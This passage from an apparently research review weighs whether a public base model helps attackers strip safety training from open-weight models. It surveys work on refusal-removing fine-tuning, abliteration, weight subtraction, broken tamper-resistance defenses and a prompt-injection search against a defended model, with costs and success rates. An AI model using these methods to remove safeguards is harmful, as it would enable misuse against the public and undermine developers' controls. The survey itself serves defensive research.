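$$E_k = \frac{\|P_k \Delta_T\|_F^2}{\|\Delta_T\|_F^2}.$$

This share grew steadily with $k$ and was about the same for harmful updates, mathematics updates and randomly chosen subspaces. But keeping only the part of an update that lay along these directions affected behavior more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. It made the mathematics model better at mathematics and the harmful model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that the model is generally sensitive to training in these directions.

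They next mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, at 20% of the total, and tried to remove the harm from the resulting update by deleting the part inside the subspace. Mathematical accuracy fell along with harmfulness. Deleting the alignment directions reduced accuracy more than deleting random ones did, for about the same reduction in harm.

It was still possible that safety had its own subspace somewhere else. To check, the researchers compared the main directions of the updates with each other. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit directions taken from two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ columns, the overlap is

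$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

The overlap between two sets of directions is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Two single directions at an angle of 60 degrees overlap by 0.25. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the main comparison, the largest overlap was between the harmful and mathematics updates, even though the harmful update and the alignment change both affect refusals. With the safety-tuned models, the largest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates. The researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that no linear subspace isolates it.

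This is good evidence that the weight difference between a base model and a finished one doesn't show clearly where the safeguards are, but weaker evidence that no method could isolate them. The difference includes instruction tuning, so its largest directions would reflect general learning even if refusals had a small subspace of their own. The targeted version only reduces this problem, because fine-tuning a base model on safe answers also teaches it to answer questions. The overlap measure also ignores sign, so it can't distinguish an update that strengthens refusals from one that weakens them along the same direction.

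Ponkshe and colleagues' results also conflict less with those of Wei and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much training had changed them. Wei and colleagues ranked weights by their effect on refusals and excluded those needed for other tasks. Without that exclusion, they too found heavy entanglement. The disagreement with Zhou and colleagues is harder to settle. Both groups projected onto subspaces, but Zhou and colleagues were adding refusals back to a damaged model, while Ponkshe and colleagues were trying to remove harm from a mixed update. Adding refusals back could work even if the directions used also serve other purposes.

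### Weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for a different set of weights, the ones a model needs to write a harmful answer once it is no longer refusing. They first made a version of each safety-trained model that complied with harmful requests, and collected its answers. They then scored the weights with a variant of the 2024 method that keeps the sign of each score, which distinguishes weights that help produce those answers from weights that suppress them. Finally, they set the weights that help produce the answers to zero, except those important to ordinary tasks.

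The set was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Removing these weights made the models safer, and the table gives their StrongREJECT scores under attack before and after the removal. Removing the same number of random weights of similar magnitude had almost no effect. For the row on harmless fine-tuning, the researchers removed the weights first, then trained the models on ordinary instructions, which tends to erode refusals.

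| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Prompt with 256 invented harmful exchanges | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Translation with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |

The protection was weaker against someone who could change the weights. When the researchers removed the refusals and also supplied the start of a harmful answer, the Llama model scored 0.67 without the protection and still scored 0.35 with it. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the scores, which shows the knowledge was still there, although a second grader judged many of the restored answers less useful than the original model's. The harmful knowledge was also imperfectly separated from harmless skills, and the share of harmless finance questions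 that the Llama model refused rose from 2.3% to 70.1%.

Orgad and colleagues used base models only to study where this separation comes from. They allowed each model to lose up to 0.05 in accuracy on a trivia test and measured how far harmfulness could fall. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 47.5% in the base model and 92.2% in the safety-trained one. Across the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, the reduction rose from 37.1% in the base model to 82.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 98.0% after preference training. The Qwen base models were an exception, with reductions above 93%, but they already refused some requests. Safety training seems to make these weights easier to separate, so the finished model is a better place to look for them than the base model.

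The same paper also located refusal weights using only the safety-trained models. In all three models, removing these weights from just five to seven consecutive layers raised the StrongREJECT score to about 0.7, as much as removing them throughout the model. The researchers chose refusal weights in two ways, one of which selected about 2,600 times as many as the other. Both had similar effects on behavior, but in the Llama model the two sets overlapped by only 0.02%. There may therefore be no single set of "safety weights" to find by comparing a model with its pre-safety version.

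### Whether an earlier checkpoint would improve the search

None of these groups ran the same search with and without the pre-safety model, so we can only infer how much access to it helps. Wei, Zhou, Orgad and their colleagues all found weights or directions that control refusals or harmful answers without needing the pre-safety model. Ponkshe and colleagues, whose method required it, found nothing specific to safety. An unmitigated model might work better than a base model, because subtracting its weights from those of the safety-trained model would remove most of the changes made by instruction tuning. But an attacker who had an unmitigated model would rarely need to search for what controls refusals.

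Knowing exactly which weights produce refusals would help an attacker little, because fine-tuning adjusts whichever weights reduce the loss, without the attacker having to locate them.

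## Starting from the base model or from the safety-trained one

When a developer has published both the base model and the safety-trained model, an attacker can start fine-tuning from either one. One simple route is to teach the base model to follow instructions, using examples that contain no refusals. The other is to train the safety-trained model to stop refusing.

Starting from the base model should avoid the work of removing refusals, while starting from the safety-trained model avoids having to train it to act as an assistant. Neither model has an obvious advantage in knowledge, which comes mostly from pre-training.

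### The dispute over Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as both base models and chat models. The company's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes three parts to the chat models' safety training. The first was supervised training on safe answers to adversarial prompts, and the second was reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for safety. The third trained the model to answer as if an instruction to be safe and responsible came before each request.

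Some people warned that anyone with the weights could fine-tune these safeguards away. Others replied that nobody needed to, because Meta had also published the base models. They were also puzzled that Meta had held back the 34-billion-parameter version because it lacked time to test its safety, since that reason applied only to the chat model.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attacked the chat models rather than the base models. They used LoRA on a single GPU and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating training data. Their fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model refused 5 of 520 harmful instructions in a public test set and 5 of 783 in a set of their own. The original chat model had refused 744 of those 783. General ability did not suffer, with accuracy going from 0.62 to 0.63 on a broad knowledge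 test and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a common-sense test.

Lermen and his co-authors' blog post about the work, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, partly explains why they used the chat models, "which were already instruction fine-tuned". Other people had already published "uncensored" versions of Llama 2, mostly by training the base model on instruction data without refusals. According to a reply to a reader under the post, the experiment was meant to show that current safety training does not survive LoRA. Meta's paper had not discussed that threat.

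The critics were right that an attacker could instead start from the base model to get a Llama 2 model without refusals. But Lermen and his co-authors wanted to know whether the safety training would hold once the weights were public, and they could only test that by attacking the chat model.

The blog post also roughly compares the two routes. Uncensored models that other people had made, mostly from the base model, complied with the large majority of harmful prompts but refused slightly more often than the models made from the chat versions. This is weak evidence, because the post gives no figures and the models differed in their training data. Lermen and his co-authors also counted most refusals by searching for stock phrases, although a person read all of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers to their own test set.

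The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes for less than 50 cents. The resulting change fits in a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model, so only one person has to do the training. These models are now old, but even then, starting from the base model could have saved an attacker only these small sums.

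### Using a base model without further training

An attacker could also skip the training and prompt the base model, but the results are often useless. When Hossain and colleagues read ten responses to harmful requests from the base version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, nine continued the request instead of answering it and one was incoherent. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.31 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.64 for the instruction-tuned version, probably because the base version followed instructions poorly.

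Base models give much better answers to malicious questions when the prompts are carefully designed. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested five base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 240 malicious questions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. The models averaged between 2.24 and 3.13 with plain questions, and between 3.80 and 4.30 with carefully designed prompts. The corresponding chat models, after fine-tuning on harmful examples, averaged between 2.96 and 3.93, and each scored lower than its base model did with the designed prompts.

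That average can be misleading, because an answer can be clear and accurate without helping the attacker. Under a different prompting method, the Llama 2 70B base model averaged 3.29 despite scoring 1.22 for relevance, where 1 means that the answer is off topic or a refusal. The fine-tuned chat models were probably also a weak baseline. The 70B chat model scored 3.14 for relevance, although Lermen and his co-authors had reduced the same model's refusals to below 1%. Wang and colleagues showed that people can misuse a base model without training it, but not that it works better than a safety-trained model after a strong attack. They still favor publishing base models, because companies and researchers build on them.

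### The same attacks on both kinds of model

The best evidence on the choice of starting point comes from TamperBench (Hossain et al.), which ran the same attacks on base and finished models. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and a seventh alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights. The last two fine-tune on harmless text to measure accidental damage.

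An attack can fail just because the attacker chose poor training settings, which would make a model look safer than it is. The researchers therefore tried 40 configurations of each fine-tuning attack on each model. They kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. The seventh attack required too many resources for such a search, so they ran it in a single configuration. Without the limit on lost capability, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B under one attack had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

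Every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74. For Qwen3 4B, the finished model ended up less harmful than the base model, averaging 0.76 across the malicious attacks against the base's 0.84, with a worst case of 0.85 against 0.89. The other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. The finished Llama 3 models typically ended up more harmful than their base models, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

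Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller grading model. It gave lower scores overall, but the two families still differed in the same way. The table shows its average scores across the malicious attacks.

| Model | Starting from the base model | Starting from the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
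| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

At 8 billion parameters, the choice of starting point changes the average by only 0.03, and in opposite directions in the two families.

### Remaining refusals and better answers

The separate refusal and quality ratings behind the StrongREJECT scores show what made the difference. After tampering, the finished Qwen3 4B still refused 15% of harmful requests on average, compared with 9% for its base model. Its answers were also slightly less specific (4.60 against 4.76 on a scale of 1 to 5) and less convincing (4.51 against 4.65). Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and putting them into the StrongREJECT formula gives

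$$0.85 \times \frac{0.900 + 0.878}{2} \approx 0.76 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.91 \times \frac{0.940 + 0.913}{2} \approx 0.84,$$

which match the reported averages. If the finished model had refused only 9% of requests, its score would have been about 0.81. The remaining refusals therefore account for about 0.05 of the gap of 0.08, and weaker answers for the rest. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the refusal rates were almost equal, at 11% and 10%, and the small remaining gap came mainly from the quality of the answers.

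For Llama 3 8B, both versions refused 10% of requests after tampering, but the finished model gave slightly more specific and more convincing answers. The difference was larger at 1 billion parameters, where the tampered base model also refused more often, at 20% compared with 12% for the finished model. Hossain and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model better at answering, and that this improvement survives the attack. If so, someone attacking Llama benefits from starting with an instruction-tuned model, as Lermen and his co-authors did.

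The responses that the researchers read by hand fit this account, though ten per model is a very small sample. After tampering, the finished Llama 3 8B answered directly all ten times. Its base model did so in five of the nine responses they classified, and in three others it only continued the text of the request without answering it. The finished Qwen3 4B refused twice after tampering, and its base model never did.

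The same reading suggests that the Qwen3 base model refused four of the ten requests before any tampering. Orgad and colleagues had also found that Qwen base models refuse some harmful requests, possibly because their pre-training data contained text written by AI assistants. An attacker who starts from such a base model therefore still has some refusals to remove.

### Limits of the comparison

The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, which favors the base model in the Llama comparison. Before any attack, the Llama 3 8B base model scored about 0.38 on MMLU-Pro and the finished model about 0.45. A tampered base model could fall to 0.34 and stay within the limit, while a tampered finished model had to stay above about 0.40. An attacker who wants to keep nearly all of the finished model's ability would reject the base model before attacking it. However, some of the base model's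 shortfall may come from not answering in the requested format, which fine-tuning could correct.

The test may underrate base models, because the attacks gave each one the same harmful examples as the finished model but no thorough instruction training first. Someone with more time and data could teach the base model to be a good assistant that doesn't refuse, and might get better answers from it. Hossain and colleagues did not test this, or any attack that uses both models together.

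The researchers' setup may also have worked badly with the finished Qwen3 4B. Before tampering, five of its ten responses were refusals and the other five were incoherent, which is strange for a finished model. If the same problem affected the tampered version, the setup would partly explain its lower score.

The reversal between families is also hard to explain because Meta has described the safety training of its Llama models at length, while the details of Qwen's training are unknown. The families differ in data and design too, so the comparison can't show whether Qwen3's remaining refusals come from stronger safety training or from something else.

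### Removing refusals with no base model at all

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how effectively attackers can remove safeguards when they have only the safety-trained model. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, but complied with up to 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards.

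The attacks hardly changed the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing refusals therefore makes more hazardous knowledge available from a larger model. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gave a score below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, but after the attacks the score rose steadily with size. This score is only a rough guide, because a model that can answer a multiple-choice question may not be able to give usable instructions.

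Fine-tuning did lower the quality of ordinary answers. On harmless trivia questions, a grading model rated the fine-tuned Llama models' responses 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals', with a smaller loss in larger models. Starting from a base model might help an attacker avoid this damage, but so can a different attack on the finished model. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction from a chat model's internal activations suppresses refusals while leaving most other behavior intact, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) starts from this finding. When Dombrowski and colleagues used this attack, the quality of the trivia answers barely changed.

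*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) found a similar difference in six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction cut average performance on general tasks by 2.2%, while fine-tuning cut it by 13.4%. The fine-tuning data were mostly harmless, as they might be if an attacker wanted to get past a company's checks, so someone with the weights could mount a stronger attack. Removing the refusal direction also didn't always work. In a Qwen3 4B reasoning model, it lowered refusals only from 81.2% to 70.6%, while fine-tuning lowered them to 34.8%.

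If newer models resisted such methods better, attackers could gain more from starting with a base model. In November 2026, Young tested whether newer models are more resistant, using five pairs of older and newer models that included Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B. For each edited model, an automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful prompts the model still refused.

The newer models were not consistently harder to change. Removing refusal directions left them refusing between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than the older models. With a newer method that doesn't rely on directions, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. That method left Gemma 4 31B refusing 0.6% of the prompts, compared with 26.6% for Gemma 2 27B, but left Qwen3.8 27B refusing 40.4%, compared with 6.1% for its predecessor.

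Most of these figures come from a single run, and repeated runs on the smallest models typically varied by about 9 points. Young also gave every attack a fixed search budget, and some versions that other people had already published refused less often. One edited version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, while Young's best refused 14.0%. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. The average capability of these public versions stayed within 1 percentage point of the original's. A low refusal rate does not guarantee useful answers, but these results give little evidence that attackers need a base model to remove refusals from current models.

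### Training that is meant to resist tampering

A developer could try to change this by training the finished model so that its refusals survive an attack. If this worked, a public base model would become more useful to an attacker, as with deeper alignment. But independent testers have so far broken most of these defenses. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone even state-of-the-art safety fine-tuning and unlearning within dozens of training steps.

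Hossain and colleagues tested five published variants of Llama 3 8B with built-in defenses. Only one, TAR, clearly reduced the worst-case score, by 0.12. Its developers simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and adjust the model so that it still refuses afterwards. After the malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, so it had already lost much of the capability an attacker would want.

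The researchers then applied seven defenses themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. When they tuned two of the defenses against a deliberately weak attack, one cut the score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But every tuned defense still allowed a score of at least 0.82 against the full-strength version of that attack.

Some defenses block the attack their developers had in mind but not a simpler one. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM by removing refusal directions instead of fine-tuning. SEAM is meant to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. On one set of harmful prompts, the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM rose from 2% to 73%, not far below the 85% for the undefended model. With TAR,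 it rose from 5% to 26%.

These rates somewhat favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it. When they used separate prompts to choose a single variant in advance, that variant succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and 6% against TAR. TAR therefore does resist this attack, but on another set of prompts the full search over variants still succeeded against it 62% of the time.

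TAR also shows how a base model could help an attacker. Suppose a developer published the Llama 3 8B base model along with only the TAR version of the finished one. Attacks on the TAR version would reach a score of about 0.76, while attacks on the undefended models of this size that Hossain and colleagues tested, including the base model, reached 0.86 to 0.90. The base model also scores about twice as high as the TAR version on MMLU-Pro. An attacker would therefore have good reason to start from the base model, so TAR would provide very little protection.

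### The room left for a base model

For ordinary finished models, the TamperBench scores put rough limits on the marginal value. Let $H_S$ be the score of the best attack on the finished model, and $H_P$ the score of the best attack on the base model. An attacker with both can use whichever is higher, and no score can exceed 1. If both attacks keep enough capability, then

$$\max(0,\; H_P - H_S) \;\le\; V \;\le\; 1 - H_S.$$

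For Qwen3 4B, this puts $V$ between 0.04 and 0.15. For Llama 3 8B, the best attack on the finished model reached 0.88, so $V$ is at most 0.12, and starting from the base model instead would have gained at most 0.02. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on larger finished models, reaching 0.88 for Qwen3 32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, so $V$ is at most 0.12 and 0.07 for these models. Qwen3 32B has no public base model, yet attacks on it did almost as well as the attacks that reached 0.89 on Qwen3 8B, which has one.

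The actual room for improvement is probably smaller than these upper limits. None of the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored above 0.90, whether the attack started from the base model or the finished one, so an attacker with both models is unlikely to score close to 1. Stronger attacks on the finished model would leave even less room for improvement. If removing the refusals costs a few dollars, access to the base model can't save much money either.

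A base model could still help an attacker get better answers, and these scores only partly measure answer quality. But the attacker would have to get something from it that the finished model lacks. In the Llama comparison, the finished model gave better answers than the base model, so just starting from the base model would not be enough.

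## Subtracting one model's weights from another's

An attacker who has both models can also combine them without any training. The difference between their weights contains everything the later training changed. Subtracting it from the finished model might seem to remove the safeguards in one step. Researchers have reduced other unwanted behavior in roughly this way.

### How the arithmetic works

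Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called such a difference a task vector. If a model has weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ before fine-tuning on some task and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ afterwards, the task vector is $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. Anyone can add it to a model $\theta$ with the same architecture, after multiplying it by a chosen strength $\lambda$:

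$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau.$$

Adding the vector to the original model at a strength of 1 produces the fine-tuned model. A negative strength subtracts the vector, which made the original model worse at the task in these experiments and changed little else.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector of weight changes from the original model lowered that model's share from 4.8% to 0.8%. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments worked less well, leaving 1.8% of outputs toxic. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

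Plain subtraction has since done less well on a larger model. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama 2 7B in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*. Toxicity fell from 51.4 to 17.3 on one benchmark but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on another, and the average score on four tests of general ability dropped from 35.9 to 31.5. They attributed this to overlap between the toxic vector and the vectors of harmless tasks. After they removed the parts it shared with seven other fine-tuned models, subtraction lowered the second toxicity score to 32.1 and kept the general average above 34.

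### What full subtraction returns

Consider a single weight that is 2.0 in the base model and 2.3 in the safety-trained model, so that the difference is 0.3. If an attacker subtracts a share $\alpha$ of the difference from the safety-trained weights $\theta_S$, with $\theta_P$ as the base weights, the result is

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_S - \alpha(\theta_S - \theta_P).$$

Subtracting half the difference gives 2.15, subtracting all of it gives 2.0, and subtracting one and a half times the difference gives 1.85. The same calculation applies to every other weight, so subtracting the full difference returns the base model, which the attacker must already have had to calculate the difference.

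Ilharco and colleagues didn't have this problem because they subtracted the vector from the base model, not the fine-tuned one. With the same numbers, they would have started at 2.0 and moved to 1.7. To copy them, an attacker would have to subtract more than the whole difference and go past the base model, which is called extrapolation. Stopping between the two models is called interpolation.

### Helpfulness and refusals in the same difference

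The attacker usually wants a capable assistant that doesn't refuse, and a base model is not one. Real training rarely divides neatly into instruction tuning and safety training, but suppose that the first accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3 in the example and the second for 0.1. The attacker would then want a weight of 2.2, but could calculate only the total change from the two published models.

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted the weights of the base version of Llama 2 13B from those of the chat version, then added the difference to a copy of the base model that they had trained further on Traditional Chinese text. The resulting model followed instructions in Chinese, and GPT-4 gave its answers an average of 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for the same Chinese model fine-tuned on about 80,000 examples. Adding the difference also lowered the average toxicity of the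 model's text from 0.16 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) also treats this kind of difference as representing the abilities a model gained after pre-training.

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) wanted a safety vector for repairing damaged models. They noted that common training methods teach helpfulness and harmlessness together, so subtracting the base model's weights would not isolate safety. They needed to subtract the weights of an unmitigated version of Llama 2 instead.

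The researchers made a substitute by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Earlier work had found that such training removes the safeguards but leaves the model about as helpful as before. Subtracting the substitute's weights from the original chat model's gave a difference that mainly reflected safety.

A real unmitigated model might give a cleaner difference still. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language, with instruction tuning and safety training as separate stages, so they had the weights from just before safety training. The difference between the weights before and after safety training had almost no effect on how the model processed safe inputs and mainly changed its behavior on unsafe ones. Real language is much less tidy than this artificial one, in which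 a single special token stood for every refusal.

Even a clean difference doesn't help the attacker much. In the example, the unmitigated model has a weight of 2.2. Subtracting the difference of 0.1 from the safety-trained weight gives 2.2 again, so the attacker only gets back the unmitigated model they already had. The substitute has the same problem, because anyone who has trained it already has a model that complies with harmful requests, and needed only the finished model to make it. The difference is more useful to a defender, who wants to add it to another model.

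The difference between two models' weights can contain more than the intended behavior, even when researchers train both models to isolate that behavior. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to refuse and another to comply, then applied the difference between their weights to the original model. They compared this with an edit limited to a circuit, a small set of components involved in refusing. When they matched the two edits on refusals of harmful requests, the full difference almost always made the model refuse significantly more harmless requests than the circuit edit did. This fits the evidence in the section on weights that safety is at best imperfectly separate from other abilities.

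### Subtracting only part of the difference

A partial subtraction produces a model that the attacker doesn't already have. That model would be useful to the attacker if refusals disappeared before the ability to follow instructions did.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, used 80 harmful prompts to test models along the line from the base version of Llama 2 7B to the chat version. The chat model was safer than the base model, and moving its weights slightly toward the base model's made no difference to safety as long as the prompts followed the chat model's usual format. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved the weights of four finished models in random directions. Safety stayed flat in a region around each model, which they call a "safety basin", and dropped abruptly outside it.

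They counted refusals by searching for key phrases, so the base model was counted as refusing when it was only repeating the safety instructions in the prompt. Still, the flat region suggests that an attacker would have to subtract a fair share of the difference before refusals became less frequent.

Subtracting a larger share can damage the assistant. Huang and colleagues also added their chat vector at half strength, which is equivalent to adding all of it and then subtracting half. For a second Chinese model based on Llama 2, the average rating fell from 7.07 at full strength to 4.61 at half strength. A version of that model with its own instruction tuning scored about the same either way, 7.86 at full strength and 7.89 at half. An attacker could similarly make up for the lost helpfulness with more instruction tuning, but would then have to fine-tune the model.

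Neither group measured refusals and helpfulness along the same line, so there could be a point where a model no longer refuses but still follows instructions well. No published result appears to identify such a point for a base model and its finished version, or to compare partial subtraction with ordinary fine-tuning. Partial subtraction would spare the attacker from collecting harmful training examples, but that saving would be small because fine-tuning costs only a few dollars.

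Models between two published versions have also helped attackers with prompt injection, which hides instructions in text a model is processing, such as a web page. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) examines a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist this attack. An automated search for text that defeats the defense succeeded on 90% of 20 samples when it worked through a series of models between the undefended version and the defended one. Having both versions matters to someone attacking another person's copy of a model because they can change only the text, whereas someone running the weights could undo the training.

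### Going past either model

Subtracting more than the whole difference would move a model past the base, perhaps making it even less inclined to refuse than the base is. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, tried something similar with an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. They trained it to prefer safe answers, calculated the weight difference, and added that difference to the original at various strengths. For each pair of safe and unsafe answers, they checked whether the model gave the safe one a higher probability.

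The original model preferred the safe answer in 53% of cases, and the fully trained one did so in 93%. At negative strengths, which go past the original model, the results were inconsistent, and the model did not become fully unsafe at any strength the researchers tried.

Extrapolation did reverse a preference for another behavior in the same study. Shahriar and colleagues trained the model to prefer expert medical answers to general ones, and general ones to declining to answer. At a strength of −1.2, the model preferred declining in 84% of cases, although the original had never done so. The researchers suggest that safety was harder to control because their safety data had no gradation between safe and unsafe. They tested safety only on ready-made answers, not on what the model wrote.

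This starting model could already follow instructions. Extrapolating past a true base model would presumably remove even more of the ability to act as an assistant, but there seem to be no published measurements of its effect on harmful answers.

Moving the weights in the opposite direction, past those of the safety-trained model, could strengthen refusals. Jain and colleagues found that this made a weak form of safety training more robust to jailbreaks in their small models, without harming performance on safe inputs. Results with full-sized models are worse. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned finished models on harmful answers and subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original models. They tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on five sets of harmful requests each, and in nine of the ten cases the plain subtraction made attacks slightly more successful.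 On one set, the success rate against Llama 2 rose from 19.8% to 21.7%.

When Hazra and colleagues kept only the largest entries of the difference and set the rest to zero, subtraction lowered that rate to 12.9%. The smaller entries had apparently interfered, much as the shared components did in the toxicity experiment.

### Adding safety back to damaged models

The best results with weight differences come from repairing models that have lost refusals through fine-tuning. Companies that adapt an open-weight model to a special purpose may not want to repeat its safety training. RESTA, the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, treats the damaged model as the desired one minus some amount of the safety vector $\delta$. If fine-tuning removed an amount $\lambda$ and the repair adds back an amount $\gamma$, then

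$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{desired}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta.$$

The repair is exact when $\gamma$ equals $\lambda$. In practice nobody knows $\lambda$, and the researchers used $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout.

For each of five purposes, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat once with LoRA and once by changing all the weights, and then added the safety vector. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model answered harmfully, according to GPT-4, and its score on a relevant task, before and after they added the vector. The original chat model answered 2.2% of the questions harmfully.

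| Fine-tuned for | Harmful answers, LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Harmful answers, all weights | Task score, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.0 → 15.0 | 65.0 → 64.2 | 28.9 → 7.1 | 65.8 → 65.8 |
| Hindi | 21.2 → 6.2 | 41.5 → 40.6 | 8.0 → 1.3 | 43.2 → 43.0 |
| English | 33.2 → 13.5 | 90.0 → 89.0 | 34.0 → 9.4 | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| Code | 46.4 → 20.9 | 15.9 → 14.6 | 27.0 → 3.9 | 18.3 → 17.7 |
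| Mathematics | 31.1 → 10.5 | 26.4 → 26.4 | 12.9 → 1.8 | 31.4 → 31.8 |

On average, harmful answers fell from 33.6% to 13.2% for the LoRA models and from 22.2% to 4.7% for the fully fine-tuned models, with little loss in the task scores. The 100 questions used to make the unsafe substitute came from the same set of 550, which may make the repair look more effective than it is. But the repair also worked on a separate set covering different topics, where harmful answers fell from 18.2% to 5.9% with LoRA and from 10.6% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. It worked less well in other languages. When the researchers translated the questions into Vietnamese, the repaired LoRA models gave harmful answers to 27.4% of them, down from 53.6% before the repair.

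Later tests on newer models show that the safety vector can interfere with the task. Zhou and colleagues compared RESTA with their own method, LSSF, which adds back only a low-rank part of the safety vector. Each entry below gives the share of harmful requests refused, then the task score. The task score is accuracy for the topic tasks and, for medical questions, how closely the model's answers match reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

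| Model and task | Before repair | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news topics | 4%, 0.86 | 51%, 0.69 | 100%, 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 11%, 0.44 | 91%, 0.18 | 99%, 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news topics | 9%, 0.91 | 99%, 0.92 | 100%, 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, question topics | 20%, 0.68 | 94%, 0.63 | 100%, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical questions | 21%, 0.44 | 99%, 0.34 | 99%, 0.42 |

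RESTA restored most refusals in four of these five cases, but it more than halved the Llama model's score on medical questions. LSSF restored nearly all refusals in every case and never lowered a score by more than 0.02. RESTA's safety vector came from an unsafe model made for the purpose, so the drop in the Llama model's medical score is further evidence that fine-tuning a finished model on harmful answers changes more than its refusals.

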